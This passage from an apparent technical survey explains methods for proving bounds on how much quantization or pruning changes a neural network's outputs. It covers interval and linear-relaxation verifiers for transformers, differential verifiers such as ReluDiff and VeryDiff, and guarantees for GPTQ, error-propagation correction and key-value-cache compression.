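Zonotopes offer another way to carry bounds through attention. DeepT, a 2021 verifier by Bonaert and colleagues, uses an extended form called a multi-norm zonotope, according to Liu and colleagues. Wei and colleagues add that DeepT enforces the constraint that attention weights sum to one, which Shi and colleagues did not use.

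### Transformers that have been verified

Shi and colleagues tested classifiers that judged whether a review was positive or negative. The models had one to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 entries. For each of ten reviews, they computed a radius within which they could prove that moving one word's vector in any direction leaves the answer the same. They also replaced the word with every other word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changed the answer. The true safe radius can't be larger than the distance to that word.

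The table gives average radii in ordinary Euclidean distance for models trained on Yelp reviews.

| Layers | Proved with intervals | Proved with linear relaxation | Distance to the nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance in the last column barely changes with depth, so the radii shrink mostly because of the method, not because the model becomes more fragile. Each extra layer divides the interval radius by roughly 300 to 1,400 but the linear-relaxation radius by only two to three. At three layers, the linear-relaxation radius is only 7% of the distance in the last column. On shorter film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), it is 29%.

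These experiments also show how limited the guarantee is. The vocabulary is finite, so trying every replacement shows the effect of changing one word without a proof. The proof also covers vectors that correspond to no word, and it can handle changes to two words at once, where trying every combination is impractical. Allowing a second word to change roughly halves the radius.

Attention is hard to bound partly because each token's output depends on all the tokens. A fully backward analysis has to track every pair of positions, so Shi and colleagues carry bounds forwards through attention and backwards through the other layers. On smaller models, this cut computation time on Yelp reviews from about 140 seconds to about 26, with almost the same radii.

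Liu and colleagues verified models with up to six layers and vectors of 512 entries, as well as TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. With one layer, their methods proved about the same radii as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, their slower method proved radii up to 3.6 times as large, and their faster one up to 1.8 times. The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest provable radius for one task on SST, using two NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards.

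| Model | Shi and colleagues' method | Rule for choosing planes | Optimized mix of planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

In a smaller test on a three-layer model at a fixed radius, optimizing the planes raised the provable margin by 0.5%, using the softmax limits of Wei and colleagues raised it by 1.2%, and doing both raised it by 1.6%. These refinements help, but a six-layer model that chooses between two classes is still much smaller than a language model with dozens of blocks and tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

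The tested models also differ from language models in their normalization. Shi et al. and Liu et al. both removed the step that divides each vector by its spread, because division by an uncertain number is hard to bound tightly. Standard language models keep this division, and the norm-based bounds rely on it to limit the length of a sublayer's input.

### From input changes to weight changes

All of these transformer verifiers keep the weights fixed and vary the input. Sosnin and colleagues vary the weights, but in fully connected and convolutional networks without attention, so none of these results certifies a compressed transformer.

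The input certificates directly cover one form of compression, rounding the table of token vectors, because this only changes the input if the rest of the model is unchanged. On Yelp, Shi and colleagues' average radius for the change in each entry falls from 0.043 with one layer to 0.006 with three. Since rounding moves an entry by at most half a step, a three-layer model could tolerate a rounding step of about 0.012 for one word's vector. But rounding the table changes the vectors of all the words in a review, and these certificates allow changes to only one or two.

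Treating each weight as an additional input that varies within a small interval can cover the other matrices. An ordinary linear layer then multiplies two uncertain quantities, as attention does, and the same planes bound the products. An attention score becomes harder to bound because the query matrix, the key matrix and both token vectors are all uncertain. The planes are accurate only while the intervals are narrow, and in the 4-bit example they are already too wide after one matrix.

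The choice of input region also matters. A proof about a known copy is useful only if it covers many prompts, because one can run the copy on any single prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words.

Bounding the two models separately can also give a loose bound when the input region is wide. If a logit ranges from −5 to 5 over the region in both models, comparing the ranges shows only that it changes by at most 10, even if compression changed nothing. Avoiding this requires tools that track the difference between the networks directly.

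### Exact verification and its cost

One can search for the exact worst case instead of enclosing the possible outputs in a larger set. Shi and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network with fixed weights, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Sosnin and colleagues say the exact problem is also NP-hard in their setting, where inputs, labels and weights can all vary.

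An exact search splits the problem into two cases, on and off, for each ReLU neuron whose sign is uncertain. Interval bounds reduce the number of cases by showing that some neurons can only be in one state. With 4-bit interval weights, the bounds would show this for almost no neurons.

In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran an exact search on a very small transformer that warns when a car is about to leave its lane. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar function made of linear pieces, and used a simplified normalization without division. The model had one layer and two attention heads with four entries each. It read ten time steps of driving data, and only the last step could change.

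Even so, the search involved about 2,500 yes-or-no variables and 700 quadratic constraints. At first, it took an average of 2,367 seconds over five test cases, and some runs stopped at a one-hour limit. Using tighter intervals and starting the search close to the original input reduced the average to 223 seconds. Allowing the weights to vary as well would add a product of two unknowns for almost every weight. Liao and colleagues studied networks with about 1,600 neurons, while a single feed-forward sublayer in the 4-bit example has 16,384 for each token.

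## Does analysing the two networks together tighten the bound?

Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by 1, and compression changes that weight to 1.01. If x lies between −1 and 1, the original output lies between −1 and 1, and the compressed output between −1.01 and 1.01. These ranges alone allow the outputs to differ by up to 2.01, but that would require x to be 1 in one network and −1 in the other. Both networks receive the same x, so the outputs differ by 0.01x, which is at most 0.01 in magnitude.

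Differential verification applies this idea to a whole network. It steps through both networks together and bounds the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) developed it for ReLU networks and began by proving that a network gives the same output as a copy of itself. For comparison, the two copies were joined into one network that outputs their difference, which was given to two verifiers designed for single networks. ReluVal, which uses intervals whose endpoints are formulas in the input, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which uses linear relaxation, can't prove that the outputs are equal however long it runs. ReluDiff took less than a second, because every difference it tracks is exactly zero.

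### Carrying a difference through a layer

For a linear layer, ReluDiff uses the same split as the layerwise sum, one neuron at a time. Let x_i be the original value of neuron i and d_i the amount by which the compressed network's value differs from it. The input to neuron j in the next layer then changes by

sum over i of (w'_ij d_i + Δw_ij x_i)

Like ReluDiff, the layerwise sum tracks a difference between the two networks, so it gives zero when they are identical. ReluDiff also keeps a separate signed range for each neuron and records which neurons are on or off. Errors can therefore cancel, and an error stops at any neuron that is off in both networks.

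Bounding the term Δw_ij x_i requires a range for x_i itself, so the tool has to run an ordinary single-network analysis alongside the differential one. Any looseness in that analysis carries into the difference bound, scaled down by the factor |Δw_ij|.

ReLU is harder because each of the two neurons can be always on, always off, or uncertain, which makes nine combinations. If both are on, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are off, it becomes zero. If one is on and the other off, the difference is the value of the neuron that is on. Most of the precision is lost when at least one neuron is uncertain.

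For example, take ReLU(1.01x) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. The true difference lies between 0 and 0.01. Bounding the two neurons separately gives −1 to 1.01. ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so knowing that the inputs differ by at most 0.01 gives −0.01 to 0.01. (The published ReluDiff algorithm used the compressed neuron's own maximum as the upper limit in this case, which would be 1.01 here. A footnote gives the tighter limit, which the team had not yet proved when they submitted the paper.)

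Even the tighter range doesn't record that the difference is largest when x is 1, so the analysis of the next layer can't cancel it against another neuron's difference that also depends on x. If every neuron is uncertain, difference ranges then grow from layer to layer much as plain intervals do. ReLU halves an ordinary interval centred on zero but doesn't narrow a difference range, so in the 4-bit example a difference range centred on zero would widen by a factor of about 65 per layer. Nine such layers would multiply it by about 10¹⁶. Joint analysis starts from a much smaller range than separate analysis, but its bound still grows with depth.

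### Splitting the input region

When the bound is too large, ReluDiff cuts the input region in two and analyses each half. Fewer neurons are uncertain in a smaller region, so the bounds are tighter. ReluDiff chooses which input's range to cut by multiplying the width of each range by a limit on how differently the two networks respond to that input.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks, whose weights they truncated from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Of these, 45 belong to ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Three more classify handwritten digits from MNIST and have between 300 and 4,096 hidden neurons, and the last recognizes human activities from phone sensors. The tests covered 842 properties, each stating that one output changes by less than a given amount over a region of inputs. ReluDiff proved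 745 of them, while the best single-network tool proved 413.

On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff had to check about 66,000 subregions, while ReluVal needed more than 66 million. Splitting works well there because the networks have only five inputs. A single token vector in the 4-bit example has 4,096 entries, and cutting each entry's range in two would produce 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ regions. Paulsen and colleagues say it is an open question whether this kind of splitting works outside control systems with few inputs.

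The results on digits were also much weaker for the largest network. When every pixel could vary by up to 3 of its 255 grey levels, ReluDiff proved in all 100 cases that the chosen digit's score changes by less than 1 for each of the two smaller networks, but it proved this in only 22 of 100 cases for the network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. Yet the compression was very mild, since truncation to the standard 16-bit format changes all but the tiniest weights by at most about 0.1%, while the 4-bit example has a relative error of 20%.

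### Keeping the difference as a formula

Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, replace the fixed limits on a ReLU difference with linear ones. If the difference d before ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the difference afterwards lies between

−l (d − u)/(u − l)  and  u (d − l)/(u − l)

In the example with weights 1 and 1.01, these limits are 0.005x − 0.005 and 0.005x + 0.005. Over the whole region they still span −0.01 to 0.01, but because they depend on x, a later layer can cancel part of the error.

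NeuroDiff also gives some uncertain neurons a new variable for the difference between the neuron's values in the two networks. If two later neurons both use that difference, its error can partly cancel when their outputs combine. Each new variable makes the matrices larger and the analysis slower, and introducing one in a later layer erases the variables from earlier layers. NeuroDiff therefore creates only a limited number, starting with the first layers, because errors there have the most layers left to grow through.

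The paper applies each method to a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons, after rounding its weights to whole numbers. Each input ranges from −2 to 2.

| Method | Range proved for the change in output |
|---|---|
| Each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, linear limits only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

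Most of the improvement comes simply from tracking the difference between the two networks. On larger networks, NeuroDiff's two additions, linear limits and new variables, work best together. For the digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Paulsen and Wang let every pixel vary by 8 grey levels and recorded the average bound from a single pass. The bound was 3.80 with an improved version of ReluDiff, 2.39 with linear limits added, 3.77 with new variables added, and 1.30 with both.

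With pixels varying by only 3 grey levels, NeuroDiff's average bound was 0.20. The weight changes are the same in both tests, so the sixfold rise probably comes mostly from uncertain neurons rather than a larger true error. If the bound were 1.30 on every score, the margin test would pass when the top digit led by more than 2.6. The network's scores typically range from −10 to 10.

### A bound from semidefinite programming

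*Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (Li, Drummond and Duncan, 2020) analyses all the layers at once. It describes each part of the problem with quadratic constraints. For instance, a ReLU neuron with input s and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y(y − s) = 0. Other constraints describe the permitted inputs and link neurons in one network to neurons in the other.

The proof then adds up multiples of these inequalities. If some combination implies that the squared difference between the outputs is at most a given value, that value is a sound bound. Semidefinite programming, a type of optimization over matrices, searches for the multipliers that give the smallest bound. The bound has the form

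γ + γ₁‖x‖² + γ₂‖x'‖² + γ₃‖x − x'‖²

where x and x' are the inputs to the two networks. They can differ, so the method also covers a compressed network that rounds its input. It handles other activation functions too, such as tanh, as long as they satisfy suitable inequalities.

The experiments used tiny random networks, many with one input, one output and up to four hidden layers of ten neurons. For pairs of unrelated networks of this kind, the logarithm of the bound on the squared difference was within 2 of the logarithm of the actual value over most of the input range, so the bound on the difference itself was at most about 2.7 times the actual difference there. For quantized copies, the largest bound over the input range tended to be close to the largest observed error, but at a single input the bound could be far above the error. The experiments also included a bound on the effect of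 pruning eight neurons from a network of 20.

The bound loosened as networks gained neurons, and the computation quickly becomes infeasible because its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and its memory use with the fourth. Going from 40 neurons to the 16,384 in one feed-forward sublayer of the 4-bit example would multiply the running time by about 5 × 10¹⁵. Li and colleagues show that a nearly tight joint bound is possible for very small networks, but their method would need a solver that uses far less time and memory to handle even the digit classifiers.

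### Rounding the activations as well

The methods above assume that compression changes only the stored weights, though semidefinite programming can also handle a rounded input. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) also covers networks that round the output of every hidden layer to a small set of values. In the paper's worked example, a small network with 4-bit weights, the largest error over the chosen inputs is 0.044 if only the weights are quantized and 0.067 if the activations are too. A bound of 0.05 proved for quantized weights alone would therefore be false for the fully quantized network.

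Rounded activations are also capped at a maximum value. A neuron in the quantized network can therefore be in six states instead of three, and the analysis has to handle 18 combinations instead of nine. QEBVerif first carries difference ranges through the layers. If this doesn't prove the required bound, it writes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program and solves it by exact search, using the difference ranges as extra constraints to speed up the search. Given enough time, the two stages together always either prove the bound or find an input that violates it.

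Zhang and colleagues tested ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, using 4 to 10 bits for weights and activations. These bit widths are much closer to practical quantization than truncating to 16 bits. Tracking the difference proved many more cases than subtracting separately computed ranges, and the ranges became tighter as the number of bits increased. The exact search then settled many of the remaining cases.

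QEBVerif bounds only the change in the score of the class that the original network chose, as do ReluDiff's experiments. These proofs don't guarantee that the two networks make the same decision, because the margin test needs a bound on the other scores too.

### Which kinds of equivalence benefit?

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) built VeryDiff, a tool that uses one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference. All three share the error terms that represent the input, so the analysis accounts for both networks receiving the same x. When the difference at a pair of neurons can't be written exactly, VeryDiff adds a new error term to the difference zonotope.

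They found that tracking the difference helps greatly when the aim is to show that the two networks' outputs stay within some distance ε of each other. On one set of MNIST problems, the tool completed 1,430% more proofs with the difference zonotope than without it. When the aim was to show that both networks always choose the same class, tracking the difference only slowed the tool down.

Suppose that class A's score minus class B's ranges from −5 to 5 over the input region in the original network, and that compression changes this gap by at most 0.5. We want to prove that B never overtakes A in the compressed network when A is ahead or tied in the original. At an input where the original gap is 0, the bound allows a compressed gap of −0.5, so the proof fails. Tightening the bound to 0.01 doesn't help, since the compressed gap could still be −0.01. A bound on the change would help only if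 it showed that compression never moves the gap towards B.

Teuber and colleagues argue that this limit applies to every form of differential verification, not only to zonotopes. The claim being verified is also often false over a large region. They note that pruning invariably changes some behaviour, which is why earlier proofs of this kind covered only small regions around chosen inputs.

Their solution is to require the same class only where the original network is confident. If the top class has a probability of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ. The ratio of the two probabilities is then at least δ/(1 − δ), so the top logit leads every other by at least

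ln(δ/(1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 this lead is 2.2. In the example above, if the original gap is at least 2.2, the compressed gap is at least 1.7, so the proof succeeds. This is the margin test with a confidence threshold in place of a measured margin. A 99% threshold gives a lead of 4.6, which allows larger compression errors but applies to fewer inputs.

The table compares how many cases each tool proved. The second network in each pair was a pruned copy of the first, and some of these copies were trained further. The particle-jet networks classify collision products at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. α,β-CROWN is a leading general verifier that extends CROWN. NeuroDiff checks a slightly different version of the ε property, so it has its own comparison.

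| Property | Networks | VeryDiff | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs within ε | ACAS Xu | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) |
| Outputs within ε | MNIST | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) |
| Outputs within ε, NeuroDiff's version | ACAS Xu | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) |
| Outputs within ε, NeuroDiff's version | MNIST | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) |
| Same class above confidence δ | Particle jets | 77 | 18 (α,β-CROWN) |

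For the particle jets, the input regions were boxes measured in standard deviations of the data, which are far larger than small balls around individual examples. But the guarantees for three networks covered very little, because both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN could prove agreement only where the original network's confidence was at least 1 − 10⁻⁷, a lead of about 16 between logits. Teuber and colleagues also expect tracking differences to help less as the weight changes grow and as errors from uncertain neurons accumulate.

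VeryDiff replaces the confidence condition with a requirement that the top logit lead every other logit by a set amount. A language model's large vocabulary would make this requirement less selective. With two classes, a lead of 2.2 means a probability of at least 0.9. With 32,000 tokens, the top token could lead every other token by 2.2 and have a probability of only about 0.03%. The proof would still be sound, but it would have to cover many inputs on which the model is not confident.

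### What a transformer would need

ReluDiff, NeuroDiff, QEBVerif and VeryDiff all handle feed-forward ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. Attention instead multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and compression changes both factors in each product. A difference bound for a transformer therefore needs a rule that bounds how much a product changes when both of its factors change.

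Let q and k be one entry of a query and one of a key, with q' = q + Δq and k' = k + Δk in the compressed model. Subtracting and adding qk' gives

q'k' − qk = (q'k' − qk') + (qk' − qk) = Δq·k' + q·Δk

The product rule follows from an exact identity, the same one that gives the rule for linear layers, with a second activation in place of the weight. Suppose q and k each lie between −10 and 10, and compression moves each by at most 0.01. Bounding the original and compressed products separately gives a bound of about 200 on their difference, while the product rule gives about 0.2.

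The error in q is multiplied by k, and the error in k by q, so the bound depends on the size of the activations. If q and k could reach 100 instead of 10 and the errors stayed at 0.01, the bound would rise from 0.2 to 2. Errors caused by changed weights usually grow with the activations, which is why the bound on a score's error rises with the square of the token vector's length.

A score adds up many such products. With 128 entries per query, and division by √128, errors of 0.01 in entries of size 10 could change a score by up to about 2.3. In the 4-bit example, applying the rule to the lengths of whole vectors gives a limit of about 370 on the score error. This matches the earlier error budget, which already uses this split. A differential verifier could improve on that limit only by using information about individual entries, such as their signs and which errors cancel.

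The nearest precedent is DiffRNN. Zhang and colleagues note that it extended differential verification to recurrent networks but did not split the input region. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time, and common designs multiply a stored value by a "gate" computed from the current input. Compression changes both factors, as it does in attention. But a gate, unlike a query or key, normally lies between 0 and 1, so the term g·Δc, where g is the gate and Δc is the error in the stored value, is never larger in magnitude than Δc.

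Softmax needs a rule of its own because over a wide input region, a token's share of attention can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in both models. Separate bounds would then allow a change of nearly 1. If compression moves no score by more than Δ, however, it changes the odds p/(1 − p) of a share p by a factor of at most exp(2Δ). The largest possible change in the share is therefore

tanh(Δ/2)

For Δ = 0.1 this is 0.05. For the score error of 2.3 in the example, it is about 0.8, so errors of only 0.01 in the queries and keys could redirect most of a head's attention in the worst case. The rule also treats each share separately and does not account for the shares summing to one. Multiplying the shares by the values then requires the product rule again.

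Normalization multiplies the residual stream h by √d/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is its length and d its number of entries. Both h and 1/‖h‖ change, so the product rule splits the change into two parts, each with a length of at most √d · ‖Δh‖/‖h'‖. Before the learned gain, the normalized vector therefore moves by at most

2√d · ‖Δh‖/‖h'‖

When d is 4096 and the stream has length 64, this is twice the error in the stream. If the length could be as small as 6.4, it would be 20 times the error. A verifier therefore has to prove a lower limit on the stream's length as well as upper limits on the errors. Plain intervals can't give a positive lower limit if every entry's range includes zero, because the zero vector then lies within those ranges. The only remaining limit is 128, the greatest possible distance between two vectors of length 64, which applies to any two inputs regardless of compression.

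## Which weaker guarantees can be given for real models?

None of the methods so far gives a useful worst-case bound on the logits of a full-size language model at 4 bits. Weaker guarantees do exist for such models. Some cover only one layer or one attention step, and others allow a small share of failures.

### One layer on calibration data

GPTQ, also called OPTQ, compresses a layer using sample texts called calibration data. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs on those texts, and let w be the weights of one output. GPTQ looks for grid weights q that keep Xq close to Xw. It rounds the weights one at a time, each time adjusting the weights not yet rounded to cancel as much of the output error as possible.

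Suppose a layer has two weights, both 0.4, two inputs that are always 1, and a quantization grid of whole numbers. The original output is 0.8. Rounding each weight to the nearest grid value gives 0 and 0, an error of 0.8. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and rounds that to 1, which reduces the error to 0.2.

Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, prove that GPTQ, run from the last weight to the first, is identical to an algorithm that László Babai published in 1986 for finding a nearby point in a lattice (a regular, possibly slanted grid of points). The possible outputs Xq form the lattice, and Xw is the target. After each rounding, the remaining weights cancel the part of the error they can reproduce. What is left is at right angles to everything they can still produce, so the leftover errors are at right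 angles to each other and their squares add up:

‖Xq − Xw‖² ≤ ¼ · (sum over j of s_j² D_j)

Here s_j is the rounding step for weight j. D_j is the squared length of the part of input column j that no combination of the columns still to be rounded can reproduce. In the tiny layer, D is 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second weight. It is 0 for the first because the second input is a copy of the first. The error is therefore at most 0.5, while plain rounding could produce an error of 1. When the steps are small, the expected squared error is about a third of the bound.

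The bound is surprisingly small for the 4-bit example. D_j can't exceed the squared length of column j, and normalization gives every row of X a length of 64. The root-mean-square error of one output over the calibration tokens is therefore at most 0.0071 × 64, or 0.46, however the inputs are correlated. That is about a third of the size of a typical output, 1.28. With interval weights, the limit for one typical input was 23, because rounding errors could add up. GPTQ's compensation prevents this buildup on the calibration data.

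The theorem assumes an infinite grid, but a 4-bit grid has at most 16 values, and compensation can push a weight past the largest one. GPTQ then clips the weight, and the bound no longer holds. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which a weight overshoots its original range by a number of grid steps proportional to √N, where N is the number of inputs. If GPTQ instead rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the expected rounding error zero, the overshoot is, with high probability, at most proportional to √(log N). For N = 4096, √N is 64 and √(log N) is about 3.

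Larger quantization steps would also prevent clipping but would loosen the bound. Chen and colleagues instead store overflowing weights separately, or use a variable-length code that can represent any whole number. On the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the variable-length version had the lowest perplexity of the methods they compared.

A bound on the average error over calibration tokens also only weakly limits the error on any one token. With 262,144 tokens, the bound of 0.46 would still allow a single token's output to change by 234 if all the error fell on it. For random rounding, Zhang and colleagues bound every output on every calibration token at once. In the 4-bit example, if each input coordinate has a mean square of 1, their limit at 99% confidence is about 93, which is still too large to be useful for an output of 1.28.

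Once both matrices exist, one can measure the error on the calibration data directly. The theorems are more useful beforehand, for explaining the algorithm. For instance, they help explain why rounding the weights with the largest inputs first works well.

New text is a harder problem. Let S be the average of xxᵀ over a set of inputs x. Between the calibration data and new text, the mean squared error changes by

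(w − q)ᵀ (S_new − S_cal) (w − q)

so the length of w − q matters. GPTQ limits it with a damping constant, usually 1% of the average squared length of the columns of X. With that setting, the limit proved by Zhang and colleagues is about 4.6 in the 4-bit example, although w itself has a length of only about 1.3. If S_new − S_cal had a spectral norm of just 0.1, the bound would allow the mean squared error to rise by 2.1, more than the squared size of a typical output.

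They expect that their results can be extended to transformer layers but leave this to future work.

### Errors from earlier layers

Qronos, a successor to GPTQ, tries to correct the errors that each layer inherits from earlier ones. It chooses weights that bring the layer's output on the compressed model's inputs close to the original layer's output on the original inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for GPTQ that includes all of the inherited error, and one for Qronos that includes only what remains after two projections, which is roughly the part that no choice of weights could correct. This may explain why Qronos performs better, although a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the error is smaller.

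Quantization Error Propagation (QEP), a 2025 method by Arai and Ichikawa, makes a similar correction. Its published guarantee was that, for any fixed rounding errors, correcting inherited error never increases the bound on the network's output error. An informal version claimed the same for the output error itself. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, refutes both with a two-layer network in which each layer multiplies its input by a single weight.

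Let both weights and the input be 1, so the output is 1, and let the rounding errors be +0.1 and −0.1. Without correction, the weights become 1.1 and 0.9, and the output is 0.99. With correction, the target for the second weight becomes 1/1.1, or about 0.909, to undo the first error. Rounding then lowers that weight to 0.809, and the output is 0.89. Correction raises the error from 0.01 to 0.11.

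The two rounding errors had nearly cancelled, and correction removed one of them. The published proof correctly shows that correction shrinks the inherited error, but it does not follow, as the proof claims, that the sum of the inherited and new errors must shrink too. If both rounding errors were +0.1, correction would reduce the output error from 0.21 to 0.11.

Correction can also increase the final error when each rounding error depends on the value being rounded, as it does in a real quantizer. Guo gives an example that rounds weights to 0, 1, 2 or 3. The network has weights 1.4, 2 and 0.72, and its output is 2.016 for an input of 1. Rounding each weight separately gives 1, 2 and 1, and an output of 2. With correction, the second weight's target becomes 2.8, which rounds to 3, and the third's becomes 0.672, which rounds to 1, so the output is 3. Each rounded weight is the best choice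 for its own layer's output, but the final error is 0.984 with correction and 0.016 without it.

These examples are consistent with the gains QEP's developers measured. Guo found that applying half of the correction beat plain rounding in every test on two eight-billion-parameter models at 4 bits. But tuning the correction's strength to lower the loss on one set of texts did not reliably lower the loss on new text.

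### Random errors instead of worst-case errors

Correction has a guarantee if the rounding errors are random. One way to make them random is subtractive dither, which adds a known random offset to each weight before rounding and subtracts it afterwards. If the rounding grid is unbounded, the error is then uniform over one step, averages zero and doesn't depend on the weight. Guo proves that, with subtractive dither, correction never increases the mean squared output error of a linear network of any depth, provided the correction strengths are between 0 and 1 and don't depend on the rounding. The proof also requires the calibration inputs at each corrected layer to be varied enough for the correction to have a unique solution.

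Suppose the rounding errors in the network with two weights of 1 have a root-mean-square size of 0.1. The mean squared output error is then 0.0201 without correction and 0.0101 with full correction. The benefit can grow with depth. In simulated 64-layer linear networks with four neurons per layer and fine rounding, full correction reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 64.

The guarantee fails for ReLU. Correction can bring a neuron's average input back to its original negative value, but ReLU passes on only the random errors large enough to make the input positive. In one two-layer example, correction raises the mean squared error from 0.0056 to 0.0082. A version of the theorem for ReLU networks requires every neuron to stay on or off as in the original network, and Guo doesn't claim that trained networks meet this condition.

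In their 2026 paper, Houache and colleagues keep the weights fixed and treat the input as random. They follow the layerwise recursion with each layer's actual stretch factor instead of its norm. This gives a quantity G that is at least as large as the output error for every input. If G has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the output error exceeds

μ + σ √((1 − δ)/δ)

for at most a share δ of inputs. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. For δ = 5%, the limit is about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and for δ = 1% it is about 10.

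This removes much of the looseness of norm-product bounds, and the method extends to self-attention. But the theorem requires the true mean and variance, and Houache and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't automatically hold for estimates from calibration data. Computing the actual stretch factors also requires running both networks, and one could then apply the inequality directly to the measured output error.

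Their other theorem limits the error at every layer, which shows where the error arises. The layers' failure probabilities add up, so each has to be very small. If a 64-layer model is allowed a total failure probability of 5%, divided equally among the 127 probabilities in the theorem, each layer needs an allowance of about 50 standard deviations. Suppose each layer multiplies the error by 0.9 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The allowance raises this factor to about 1.4, which compounds to more than a billion over 64 layers. A probabilistic bound applied layer by layer can therefore become vacuous with depth for the same reason as a worst-case one.

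Their experiments covered image denoising and diffusion models, not language models.

### Expected perplexity

Perplexity is an average over text, so one can ask how much random weight errors raise it on average. For small errors, a Taylor expansion gives an answer. Suppose the errors average zero, are independent of each other, and have variance σ_l² in layer l. The terms linear in the errors then vanish on average, as do the products of different errors, which leaves

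expected rise in perplexity ≈ ½ · (sum over l of σ_l² T_l)

T_l is the sum of the second derivatives of perplexity with respect to each weight in layer l. The rise in perplexity is linear in each layer's squared error, so one extra bit should cut a layer's contribution to about a quarter.

*Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii et al., 2024) calls a result of this kind the linearity theorem. The theorem supports the common practice of minimizing each layer's error separately and gives a way to divide a memory budget among the layers.

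Unlike a Lipschitz bound, this estimate has no product over layers, because the second derivatives already include the effect of all later layers at the actual weights and on actual text. But the expansion drops higher-order terms, so it gives an approximation, not a sound bound, and the curvature T_l has to be estimated. With relative errors of 20%, as in the 4-bit example, one would need to check that the dropped terms are small. Zhang and colleagues describe direct guarantees for perplexity as an open problem.

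Even an exact value would leave individual answers uncovered. Kadadekar's worst case lost most of its refusals while its text-quality score rose.

### One attention step at run time

A system can also compute a bound while the model runs, using the actual query instead of the worst possible one. Calver does this for the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. This cache takes about 17 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reading 128,000 tokens. Calver keeps 8-bit keys and 4-bit values in GPU memory, where they take 56% of the space the original cache would, and keeps the 16-bit originals in ordinary memory.

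At each step, every attention head goes through the following procedure.

1. Compute rough scores from the 8-bit keys, and estimate how much attention each block of 16 tokens receives.
2. Fetch the original keys for the blocks that together receive 99.5% of the estimated attention, up to a maximum number of blocks.
3. Compute the output, using the 8-bit keys for the remaining blocks.
4. Bound the error, and fetch more originals or recompute the step entirely from them if a check fails.

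If no score from an 8-bit key is off by more than Δ, and these keys receive an estimated share α of the attention, their true share is at most e^{2Δ}α. The error from the keys is then at most

2V · e^{2Δ} α · (e^{2Δ} − 1)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. The typical Δ in the paper is 0.18. With α = 0.5%, the limit is about 0.006V. If every block used 8-bit keys, no share of attention could change by more than tanh(Δ/2), and the limit would be about 0.18V. Fetching the keys that matter most therefore tightens the bound about thirtyfold. (Calver uses tanh(Δ) for the largest change and calls it tight, but it is about twice the exact limit for small Δ.)

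The error from the 4-bit values is at most the attention-weighted average of their rounding errors. The system measures each block's largest rounding error when it stores the block, so this part of the bound needs no worst-case assumption about the values.

Each head either returns an output with a known error limit or falls back to the ordinary 16-bit computation. The default settings don't cap the total error from the values, so this limit may be large. In tests with up to 128,000 tokens, the system matched the original cache within noise on language modelling and retrieval. It did worse than the original cache on some short-text tasks that depend on exact values.

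The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each new token has 1,024 limits, one per head. Calver makes no end-to-end claim. Each limit applies to the difference between two versions of one head that receive the same query and stored tokens. An error in one layer changes the queries, keys and values of the next, so the "original" keys there already contain that error. Combining the limits into a bound on the logits would bring back the layerwise recursion and its growth factors. The certificate also doesn't cover compressed weights, because its reference is the same model with an uncompressed cache.

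### Decisions on a sampled population

The last approach treats the network as a black box and bounds how often the compressed model disagrees with the original. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, introduce CERTA, a procedure of this kind. The compressed model decides whether to accept or reject a finding extracted from a patient's record. Its decision is used if its margin is above a threshold, and otherwise the original model decides.

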